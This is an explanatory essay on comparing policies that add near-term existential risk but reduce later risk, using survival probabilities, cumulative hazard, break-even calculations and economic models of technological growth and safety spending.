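# Judging risky policies by total survival probability over time

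## Two ways to judge a policy that adds risk

Some policies add risk in the near future but make the later future safer. For example, a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to develop vaccines has a small chance of releasing one, but if the vaccines work, later outbreaks do less harm. When the risk is human extinction, one way to judge such a policy is by how it changes humanity's chance of surviving the whole period ahead. A policy can raise that chance even if it adds risk at the start. Judging policies this way therefore conflicts with the natural cautious rule that nobody should do anything that makes extinction more likely in the coming years.

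An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Similarly, the death rate for 80-year-olds in a life insurer's tables describes only people who reach 80. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the hazard rate rise and fall as inventions bring new dangers and protections.

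The survival probability is the chance that no catastrophe happens by a stated date, or ever. The stated date is the horizon, and the total risk is one minus the survival probability up to that date. The baseline is the path of risk one expects without the policy.

The added-risk rule rejects any policy that raises risk above the baseline in even one period. The total-survival rule ranks policies by the probability of surviving the whole period up to the horizon. The literature has no settled terms for these rules, so both names are used here for convenience. A policy that never raises risk above the baseline passes the added-risk rule and does at least as well as the baseline on total survival. The rules can conflict only over a policy that raises risk in one period and lowers it in another.

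### An example over three periods

As an invented example, suppose the baseline carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in each of three periods. Policy B expands a hazardous line of research. Risk doubles to 4 percent in the first period, while the work goes on, then falls to 1 percent in the second and 0.5 percent in the third as the research yields protection. Policy C halts the research. Risk drops to 1 percent in the first period, then rises to 3 percent in each of the other two because humanity faces later dangers without the protection the research would have provided.

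| | Risk in period 1 | Risk in period 2 | Risk in period 3 | Survival after period 1 | Survival after period 2 | Survival after period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Policy B | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Policy C | 1% | 3% | 3% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 93.1% |

Out of 1,000 possible histories, 960 survive the first period under B, about 950 survive the second and about 946 survive the third. Under the baseline, 941 reach the end, compared with 931 under C.

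Someone who follows the added-risk rule rejects B because it adds risk in the first period and C because it adds risk in the other two, and stays with the baseline. Someone who looks only at the first period, perhaps an official whose term ends with it, picks C. Someone who follows the total-survival rule picks B.

The added-risk rule rejects B, which would raise the chance of survival by half a percentage point, but it also rejects C, which would lower it by a full point and looks attractive in the short term. Another argument for the rule is that the added danger is immediate, while the later benefit is a forecast. Still, if the figures in the table are right, following the rule means accepting a lower overall chance of survival in exchange for a safer first period.

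The policy with the highest total survival probability depends on the time horizon. If survival is counted only to the end of the first period, that policy is C. If it is counted to the end of the second, the baseline is ahead of C by a hundredth of a percentage point. B comes out ahead only when the third period is included. After that, B keeps its lead if all three paths carry the same risk, and widens it if each path continues at its last level of risk. A recommendation based on total survival should therefore state the horizon it uses.

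### The risk of doing nothing

In the example, the baseline carries a total risk of 5.9 percent. A government that rejects both policies chooses that risk, even if it doesn't see this as a choice. If the baseline risk of 2 percent per period continued indefinitely, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 periods.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which a healthy person can simply decline to play. The structure of the surgery comparison is useful, but his argument concerns the interests of people now alive rather than the survival of humanity. He says in the preface that he set the risk-minimising analysis aside for future work, so the paper does not establish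 which timing would give humanity the best chance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who analyze humanity's survival, find that catastrophe would be certain sooner or later if technology stopped at today's level and the hazard rate stayed above zero. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help either. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower. Humanity would then largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the following century, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. The result about stopping technology depends on an unlimited horizon. Over a few decades, stopping at a low hazard rate could easily be safer than continuing to advance.

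How much a risky policy could gain thus depends on how dangerous the baseline is, and the danger from natural risks differs enormously from the danger from human-made ones. For natural risks, we have a long record to judge from. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, gave the simple version of the argument in an AlterNet interview, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has lived through about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each century, the odds of surviving this long would be roughly one in 500 million.

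Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantify this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant natural extinction rate and ask which rates would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely. If the annual risk were as high as 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has lasted. A looser standard, which excludes any rate that gives less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000. Using the 2 million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers it further, to 1 in 870,000. Later writers tend to quote this last figure, which rests on the looser standard and on the assumption that modern humans share their extinct relatives' exposure to natural disaster.

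Survivorship bias could distort these bounds, since only a lineage that survived could do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested several models of how long a species might need before it could study its own past. In the simplest, the bias moves the bounds by less than a factor of two. A species facing a high extinction rate could produce observers only if they appeared unusually early, and those observers would look back on a short history. The bounds fail if scientific observers always need a fixed, very long time to develop, which the team considers implausible. Geological evidence about particular hazards also fits the low figure. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, estimates that the great lava floods associated with past mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years, and reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could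 kill everyone.

None of this covers nuclear war or engineered disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit the bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years, and say that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face. Our record of surviving these newer dangers is too short for the same calculation to rule out much. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long excludes only annual risks above about 1 in 35.

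For human-made risks, writers rely on judgement. Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural sources and one in six from all sources. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, from participants at an Oxford conference in 2008. The one-in-six and 19 percent estimates have far weaker support than the bound on natural risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his numbers are meant to be of the right order of magnitude and should not be taken as precise.

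Even a tenfold difference in the estimate of existing risk matters a great deal. Suppose a policy carries a one-off 2 percent chance of catastrophe and afterwards removes every other risk. If the only existing risk were natural extinction, at 1 in 870,000 a year, it would take about 17,600 years for humanity's total survival probability to be as high with the policy as without it. If the existing risk were one in six per century, spread evenly, it would take about 11 years. Both times would be longer for a real policy, since none removes every other risk. But anyone who accepts the one-in-six estimate may still have a strong reason to take the gamble, whereas the natural extinction estimate gives almost none.

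### Where the total-survival view comes from

Bostrom gave the view its best-known statement. In his essay "Astronomical Waste" he argued that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok considers only the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, regardless of when the danger falls, so it is the total-survival rule with an unlimited horizon. Even philosophers who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future now disagree about the maxim, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against it because the quality of a surviving future matters as well.

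The other source is an idea about history. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) observed that humans are the first species on Earth able to wipe themselves out, and that they gained this power at about the same time as the ability to travel to other planets. He imagined many civilisations reaching this point, with some setting limits on what they may do and "safely pass[ing] through the time of perils" and others perishing. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) traces this lineage in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. He notes that Parfit only asserted the claim in his written work, and credits Ord's *The Precipice* with setting out the view in considerable depth.

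Thorstad defines the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that risk will stay high for a few centuries and then fall to a low level, if humanity survives that long. MacAskill points out that if risk instead stays high indefinitely, humanity can't expect a very long future, so there is much less reason to lower the risk now.

Whether some risky policies are worth having also depends on the hypothesis. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts three centuries, with a 20 percent risk in each. Humanity's chance of getting through is 51 percent. A policy that raised the risk to 25 percent a century but cut the stage to two centuries would lift that chance to 56 percent, yet the added-risk rule forbids it. If the stage has no end and the 25 percent risk continues, the same policy lowers humanity's chance of surviving the three centuries from 51 to 42 percent.

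So the judgment depends heavily on whether the world will eventually become safe, and the evidence for that hypothesis is weaker than its prominence would suggest. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him that its supporters have mostly asserted it, but they offer an economic reason to believe it: richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

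Whether haste helps also depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a given condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of transition risk, and credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls transition risk "step risk". Leaving a dangerous condition sooner reduces state risk, but with transition risk there is no general presumption for going faster or slower.

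Policy B could involve accepting a transition risk to reduce a state risk, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of each. Bostrom's early use of this distinction supported delay. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on his book, he judged the risk of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to it. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

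## Calculating survival across several periods

To survive three periods, humanity has to get through the first, then the second, then the third, so its chance of doing so is the product of three separate chances. If r₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first period, r₂ the risk in the second and so on, the probability of surviving n periods is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Under Policy B, the risks in successive periods are 4, 1 and 0.5 percent, so the probability of surviving all three is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 94.6 percent. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) uses the same calculation for anything whose loss is permanent, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive.

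Each r in the formula must be the risk of extinction in that period if humanity survives to its start. Forecasts don't always take this form. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of extinction for each of the next three centuries. If she means 20 percent as seen from today, the three chances can be added, because humanity can go extinct only once. The total risk is then 60 percent, and the chance of survival is 40 percent. If she means 20 percent for each century that humanity reaches, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. In the first case, the values of r are 20, 25 and 33 percent. The third is 33 percent because humanity has a 60 percent chance of reaching the third century, and a third of that is the 20 percent chance of going extinct during it.

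Measuring each year's extinction risk as seen from today can also make a dangerous policy look protective. A policy with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone this year halves today's probability of extinction in each later year, because humanity is half as likely to survive to that year. The risk in each later year, if humanity survives until then, is unchanged.

### Why hazards add and probabilities do not

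If two periods each carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 75 percent. Adding the two risks gives 100 percent, because the sum counts second-period catastrophes even in cases where a catastrophe has already happened in the first. The error is slight when the risks are small. Policy B's three risks sum to 5.5 percent, and its total risk is 5.44 percent.

Hazards add exactly. To see why, divide a period into very short steps. If the hazard rate is h and a step has length Δ, the chance of getting through the step is almost exactly 1 − hΔ. For a tiny step that is almost exactly e^(−hΔ), where e is the constant 2.718. Multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents, so the chance of getting through all the steps is e to the power of minus the sum of every hΔ. As the steps shrink, that sum becomes the area under the hazard curve, which is the cumulative hazard H:

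S = e^(−H)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their model on this formula. A period's risk r corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1 − r), where ln is the natural logarithm. A risk of 1 percent becomes a hazard of 0.01005, 50 percent becomes 0.693, and 90 percent becomes 2.303. A hazard can exceed one because it is not a probability.

The chance given earlier of surviving 2,000 centuries at a 1 percent risk per century, one in 500 million, is roughly e^(−20). In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview, Ord inferred from humanity's survival so far that natural risk is below about one in 2,000 per century. But the record alone can't rule out a risk of exactly one in 2,000, because the cumulative hazard over 2,000 centuries would then be 1, which leaves a 37 percent chance of survival.

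Since S falls whenever H rises, the policy with the smallest cumulative hazard has the highest survival probability. Whether a given amount of hazard comes early or late doesn't affect survival at the horizon. The total-survival rule compares the areas under two hazard curves, rather than their heights at every date as the added-risk rule does.

### The break-even test

Suppose a policy carries a one-time risk q and then lowers the yearly hazard by d for n years. Without the policy, the chance of surviving to the horizon is e^(−H). With it, the chance is (1 − q) × e^(−H + dn). The policy therefore raises survival when

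d × n > −ln(1 − q)

For a one-time risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01005. If the policy lowers the annual hazard by 0.02 percentage points (0.0002), it breaks even after 0.01005 ÷ 0.0002, or about 50 years. Anyone who counts survival over a shorter period should reject it.

The baseline hazard H has dropped out of the test. Other disasters are equally likely to strike with or without the policy, so they reduce both survival probabilities in the same proportion and can't change which is larger. This holds even though such a disaster could end humanity before the 50 years are up and leave the gamble with no benefit. The baseline does limit d, since a policy can't remove more hazard than there is. The 17,600 years and 11 years given earlier for a 2 percent gamble come from this test, with d set to the entire existing hazard.

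The time needed to offset a risk grows faster than the risk itself. With the same d, a 10 percent risk takes 527 years to offset and a 50 percent risk takes 3,466 years, 69 times as long as the 1 percent risk.

The test assumes that the reduction holds steady, but many real benefits would fade. If the reduction starts at 0.02 percentage points a year and halves every 25 years, it removes a total hazard of 0.0072 over all future years. That is less than 0.01005, so the policy never breaks even. The value of n should also include only the years in which humanity would otherwise lack the protection. If a safer route would have delivered the same protection 30 years later, the gamble removes a hazard of 30 × 0.0002, or 0.006, which is also less than 0.01005.

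The risk q is also easier to estimate than d × n, the other side of the test, because q lies in the near future while d × n is a forecast over decades. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in an exercise in criticising influential texts, argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. If that's right, a 50-year break-even time depends on a forecast about ten times longer than any shown to be useful.

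### Survival curves that cross

The three-period example looks simpler in terms of cumulative hazard, because each period just adds its own amount to the total:

| | Cumulative hazard after period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0202 | 0.0404 | 0.0606 |
| Policy B | 0.0408 | 0.0509 | 0.0559 |
| Policy C | 0.0101 | 0.0405 | 0.0710 |

A survival curve plots survival probability against time. All three curves start at 100 percent. If the hazard is constant within each period, C has the highest survival probability until just before the end of the second period, and the baseline then has the highest until about 69 percent of the way through the third, when B overtakes it.

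B's hazard drops below the baseline at the start of the second period, but its survival curve takes another 1.7 periods to catch up. B enters the second period with 0.0206 of extra hazard from the first. It makes up 0.0102 of this in the second period and the rest during the third. If B had reduced the risk only to 1.5 percent per period, catching up would have taken until early in the sixth period. If B's advantage had disappeared before then, the survival curves would never have crossed, even though the hazard curves had.

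### When survival for ever is possible

A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. At one in a million per year, the chance of survival halves every 693,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity can have a chance of lasting for ever only if the cumulative hazard is finite. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

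Eubanks considers a convenient case where the hazard is multiplied each year by a constant b, which is less than 1. The cumulative hazard over all time is then the first year's hazard multiplied by 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b). He calls this number the "years at risk". The entire infinite future is as dangerous as that many years at the first year's hazard, or two and a half years if b is 0.6.

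The same calculation works with centuries. Suppose the risk in the first century is one in six, as Ord estimates, and the hazard halves every century after that. The whole future is then as dangerous as two centuries at one in six, and humanity has a 69 percent chance of surviving forever. If the hazard falls by only 10 percent per century, the future is as dangerous as ten such centuries, and the chance drops to 16 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumed rate of decline, for which there is even less evidence than for the present risk.

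A hazard can fall much more slowly than this and still leave a chance of lasting survival. In another of Eubanks's examples, the hazard in year n is the first year's hazard divided by n², and the years at risk come to 1.64. Dividing by n raised to a power only slightly above 1 also works, although the years at risk become very large. Dividing by n doesn't work, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which makes catastrophe eventually certain even though the hazard keeps falling towards zero.

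That last result matters less in practice than it seems to. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls in proportion to 1/n, the chance of survival stays above one half for about 7 × 10²⁹ years, far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, it drops below one half after 69 years. People choosing between these paths should not be indifferent, even though the formula gives both a zero chance of lasting for ever.

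The total-survival rule therefore cannot always rank policies over an unlimited horizon. Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.1 percent a year forever, and a policy with a one-time risk of 1 percent would cut it permanently to 0.08 percent. After 1,000 years, humanity's chance of survival is 44 percent with the policy and 37 percent without it. Over infinite time, both chances are zero, so the rule ranks the two options equally. Ranking such policies requires either a finite horizon or a reason to think the hazard will eventually fall toward zero, as the time of perils hypothesis claims.

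Eubanks also considers how a hazard could keep falling. One way is to make copies. Suppose data is stored on a drive that has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and its owner adds one more drive every year and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29 percent chance of lasting for ever. But any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the drives together, however small, brings that chance back to zero. For life on Earth, his example of such an event is a giant comet impact. By the same reasoning, settlements on other planets would make lasting survival possible only if no constant danger threatened all of them at once. Eubanks thinks that a single civilisation, which can't rely on copies, has to become steadily better at predicting its environment.

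### Combining several risks

The product formula also covers several dangers within the same period if they are independent. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, model the fraction of civilisations that survive several threats by multiplying the fractions that survive each one. Because they know little about the individual threats, they treat every survival fraction between zero and one as equally likely. Each threat then halves the expected chance of survival, and five threats reduce it to about 3 percent. This shows how quickly independent risks compound, although the figure reflects ignorance about the threats more than evidence of danger.

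In *The Precipice*, Ord shows that removing the larger of two independent risks can reduce total risk by more than their relative sizes suggest. Suppose humanity faces one risk of 10 percent and another of 90 percent. Its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, so the total risk is 91 percent. Removing the 10 percent risk lowers the total to 90 percent, a reduction of 1 percentage point. Removing the 90 percent risk lowers it to 10 percent, a reduction of 81 points. That reduction is 81 times as large, although the risk removed is only nine times as large.

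This is because removing one risk helps only in histories that would have survived the other. Removing the smaller risk saves a tenth of all histories from that danger, but the larger risk still destroys nine in ten of those. The same is true of partial reductions. Lowering the larger risk from 90 to 89 percent adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, while lowering the smaller one from 10 to 9 percent adds 0.1.

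The effect is much weaker with smaller risks. If the two risks are 10 percent and 1 percent, removing the larger does 11 times as much good as removing the smaller, which is close to the tenfold difference in their sizes. *A critique of The Precipice*, which praises Ord's mathematics here, compares a one-in-six risk from AI with a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids and concludes that eliminating the first is at least 17,000 times as valuable. If these were the only two risks and they were independent, the ratio would be about 20,000, but the difference hardly matters because the one-in-six figure is so uncertain.

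### Risks that depend on one another

Real risks are seldom independent. A world whose governments can't cooperate is probably worse at preventing both wars and pandemics, so the two dangers tend to threaten the same histories. Dangers can also tend to avoid each other. Strict worldwide surveillance might make an engineered pandemic less likely and a permanent tyranny more likely. The table keeps Ord's 10 and 90 percent and changes only how far the two risks overlap:

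| How the risks are related | Total risk | Cut from removing the 10% risk | Cut from removing the 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller strikes only where the larger does too | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| The two never strike in the same history | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

The larger risk deserves priority in every row, but the value of removing the smaller one ranges from 0 to 10 points. If a policy would reduce a small risk but increase risk elsewhere, where the value falls in that range could easily determine whether the policy is worthwhile.

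Some catastrophes might need more than one cause. In *Combination existential risks*, Brennan (2019) points out that the extinctions of other species often have several causes, and considers how events that humanity could survive singly might together prove fatal, such as a nuclear war that shrinks the population, followed by a pandemic. Suppose that each of these events has an independent 10 percent chance of happening, and that only the combination kills everyone. The total risk is then 1 percent. Assessing each event by itself would put the risk at zero, yet preventing either one would remove the whole 1 percent. The benefits of preventing each event add up to 2 percentage points, twice the total risk, so one can't divide that risk neatly among its causes.

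*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers in the field, citing *The Precipice* as an example, for treating existential risks as nearly independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which is the biggest. The objection is fair against anyone who multiplies survival probabilities without checking whether the risks overlap. It has less force against Ord's measure of a risk's importance, which is how much it contributes to the total risk. That contribution can be defined even when risks depend on each other, although it is then harder to estimate.

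Ord applies the same measure to what he calls risk factors, conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one themselves. He took the idea from global health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, across all the diseases to which smoking contributes. His main example is war between great powers. He suggests that if such a war were impossible, total existential risk this century might fall by as much as a tenth. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, that is a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points, more than 160 times his estimate for all natural risks together.

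The figures for nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a great-power war would worsen already include those 1.7 points, so listing the points separately would count them twice. The calculation should still include a policy's effect on a risk factor. If a new pandemic defence worked as intended and cut total risk by half a point, but also made a great-power war likely enough to add a full point, humanity's chance of survival would fall.

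## How the pace of technology changes total risk

Like great-power war, the general pace of technology affects many dangers at once. A government that doubles research funding, or taxes research heavily, changes when almost every new weapon and safeguard arrives. Whether this raises or lowers total risk depends partly on the mix of state and transition risk, a distinction Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*.

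Moving faster reduces a state risk because people are exposed to it for less time. Delay helps with a transition risk only if people use the time to make the change safer, and moving faster helps only if waiting has dangers of its own.

A technology can carry a transition risk when it arrives and a state risk for as long as it exists. Much of the danger from nuclear arsenals lies in living alongside them year after year, and a method for engineering a pathogen stays dangerous long after its discovery. The fact that human-made risks far exceed natural ones is therefore not enough to show that most existential risk comes from transitions, as is argued on the EA Forum. Nor can a government decide whether to hurry from the two labels alone.

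The fullest attempt to calculate how the pace of technology changes total risk began with *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft Aschenbrenner posted for comment in 2019. He wrote the 2020 version alone. Trammell joined him for the December 2024 version, which uses a different model. In December 2025 they published a revision in which they look for the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk.

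### Passing through dangerous levels faster

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "technology" broadly, to include vaccines and the theory of deterrence as well as pathogens and bombs, so a higher level can be more or less dangerous than the one before. If technology keeps advancing, humanity passes through each level once, whatever the pace. One can therefore add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year.

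In the following invented example, humanity has three levels to pass through before it is completely safe:

| Level of technology | Hazard per year | Years at normal pace | Hazard added | Years at double pace | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Second | 0.3% | 20 | 0.060 | 10 | 0.030 |
| Third | 0.05% | 20 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 60 | 0.090 | 30 | 0.045 |

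Doubling the pace halves the time at every level and so halves the cumulative hazard. Humanity's chance of reaching safety rises from 91.4 to 95.6 percent. In general,

H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ [h(A) ÷ s(A)] dA

where A is the level of technology, h(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The second integral follows from the first because a small advance dA takes a time of dA ÷ s(A). Speed appears only in the denominator, so a higher speed at any level means a smaller total.

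The faster path reaches the second level after 10 years, and for the next decade its hazard is three times the baseline's. After 20 years, humanity's chance of having survived is 96.1 percent on the fast path and 98.0 percent on the slow one. The fast path's survival probability becomes the higher of the two only in year 28, so anyone who cared only about the first two decades would reject it. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this reverses the usual association between caution and concern for the distant future. In their model, concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down.

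The acceleration also has to bring forward the end of the dangerous level, though. If a burst of research brought the second level forward by 10 years and progress then stalled until the third level arrived on its original date, humanity would spend 10 years at a hazard of 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which would add 0.02 to the cumulative hazard.

The result also assumes that the cumulative hazard is finite, so that there is some chance of surviving forever. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves that chance at zero, but a permanent acceleration can sometimes raise it above zero. For example, suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival. Accelerating technology so that it grows with the square of time makes the hazard fall as 1/t², which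 is fast enough for lasting survival to be possible.

### When the danger lies in the change itself

The calculation so far treats all risk as state risk, so the benefit of leaving dangerous states quickly is unsurprising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also consider a hazard that depends on how fast technology is changing. The examples in their slides are a laboratory at the frontier of virology and an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate.

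They assume that the hazard per year is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). The time needed to make a given amount of technological progress is inversely proportional to speed, so the total risk of making that progress is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Going faster therefore raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

For an illustration, take a stretch of technology that needs 10 years at the normal pace, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year at that pace. The table gives the cumulative hazard of covering it:

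| Exponent on speed | Half pace (20 years) | Normal pace (10 years) | Double pace (5 years) | Permanent halt at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 |

An exponent of 1 fits a series of experiments in which the risk of each doesn't depend on how many are under way at once. The economist Charles Jones modelled dangerous technology this way in his 2016 article "Life and Growth", using what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call his "Russian roulette" model. Each advance is like a pull of the trigger. Two pulls in one year are no more dangerous than one pull a year for two years, so only the number of pulls matters. Jones found that a sensible society stops after a finite number of advances if the value people place on extra consumption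 falls steeply enough as they get richer.

An exponent above 1 means simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done one after another. That could happen if people learn from each experiment how to do the next one safely, or if inspectors can watch only a few laboratories at a time. An exponent below 1 means running experiments together reduces their combined risk, perhaps because one period of heightened alert covers them all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate the exponent, and it could easily differ between technologies. Whether moving faster raises or lowers transition risk depends on its value.

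### Stopping is different from slowing down

The last column of the table doesn't continue the pattern of the others. With an exponent of 0.5, half pace is more dangerous than the normal pace, yet a permanent halt removes the danger completely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that humanity still makes every dangerous advance if it slows down, but never makes the later ones if it halts. So if all risk came from transitions, a permanent halt would be the safest path, even where slowing down was more dangerous than keeping the normal pace.

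With pure state risk the order is reversed. A slowdown prolongs the exposure, and a halt makes it endless.

The real world has both kinds of risk, and the 2025 revision covers this case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in its abstract that the growth rate at which total risk is lowest is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the reasoning. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk, and the best rate may be finite. The best rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

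A "positive" rate may still be slower than today's. Suppose the 10-year stretch carries a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year plus a transition hazard with an exponent of 2. If the transition hazard at today's pace is also 0.1 percent a year, today's pace is the safest. If it is 0.4 percent, the safest pace is half today's, which lowers the cumulative hazard of the stretch from 0.05 to 0.04. Slowing to a quarter of today's pace raises it back to 0.05. If the transition hazard is 0.025 percent, the safest pace is double today's.

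2PM concludes from the revision that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. But that doesn't follow from the passages it quotes, which rule out a complete standstill but leave open whether the present pace is too fast or too slow. Settling this would require knowing how today's state risk compares with today's transition risk, and how steeply transition risk rises as progress speeds up.

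### Why a richer society might become safer

This all assumes that the hazard eventually falls. The economic argument is that safety is a luxury, so people who are already comfortable will give up more for it. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, in this model, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, other things being equal, but growth also makes society rich enough to shift heavily towards safety sooner. That could mean fewer dangerous years overall. The 2020 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner covers cases in which risk falls, rises, or rises very rapidly with the size of the economy. In the last case, growth might not be able to prevent a catastrophe.

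In the 2024 model, technology grows at a steady rate and a planner, meaning an idealised government, decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Giving it up might mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, A is the level of technology and also the most that society could consume, and x is the share of this it actually consumes. The exponent α is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless the planner acts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this deliberately, to find out whether survival is possible even if every advance is harmful in itself. They also assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society which held its consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety could bring the hazard down.

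At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor, an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they might lose is not yet very valuable. The hazard rises with technology. Eventually consumption is plentiful enough, and the future valuable enough, that it becomes worth giving up some consumption for safety, and from then on the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

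Whether the hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. Economists measure this by the curvature of the utility function, written γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar is divided by 2^γ, so it falls to half if γ is 1 and to about a third if γ is 1.5.

The threshold for γ is exactly 1. When the planner gives up 1 percent of consumption, the amount given up is proportional to total consumption, C, and the value of each unit is proportional to C^(−γ), so the welfare loss is proportional to C^(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, this loss shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The value of the future levels off at a positive amount, so the planner keeps spending on safety until the hazard has fallen in proportion to the loss. If γ equals 1, the loss stays the same while the value of the future grows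 steadily, and the hazard falls as 1/t, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

When γ is below 1, faster technological growth can even shorten humanity's expected lifetime. A society that stagnated early, while the hazard was very low, would probably last a long time. A fast-growing society would soon reach a higher hazard, and its planner would be content to stay there.

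Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a simulation that begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, a central value from the economic literature, and let technology grow by 2 percent a year. They take today's hazard, 0.1 percent a year, from the climate economist Nicholas Stern. They chose the remaining parameters partly to make the curve easy to see, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about another 25 years, to a little under 0.2 percent a year, and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65 percent. A sudden jump to the level of technology otherwise expected in 10 years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

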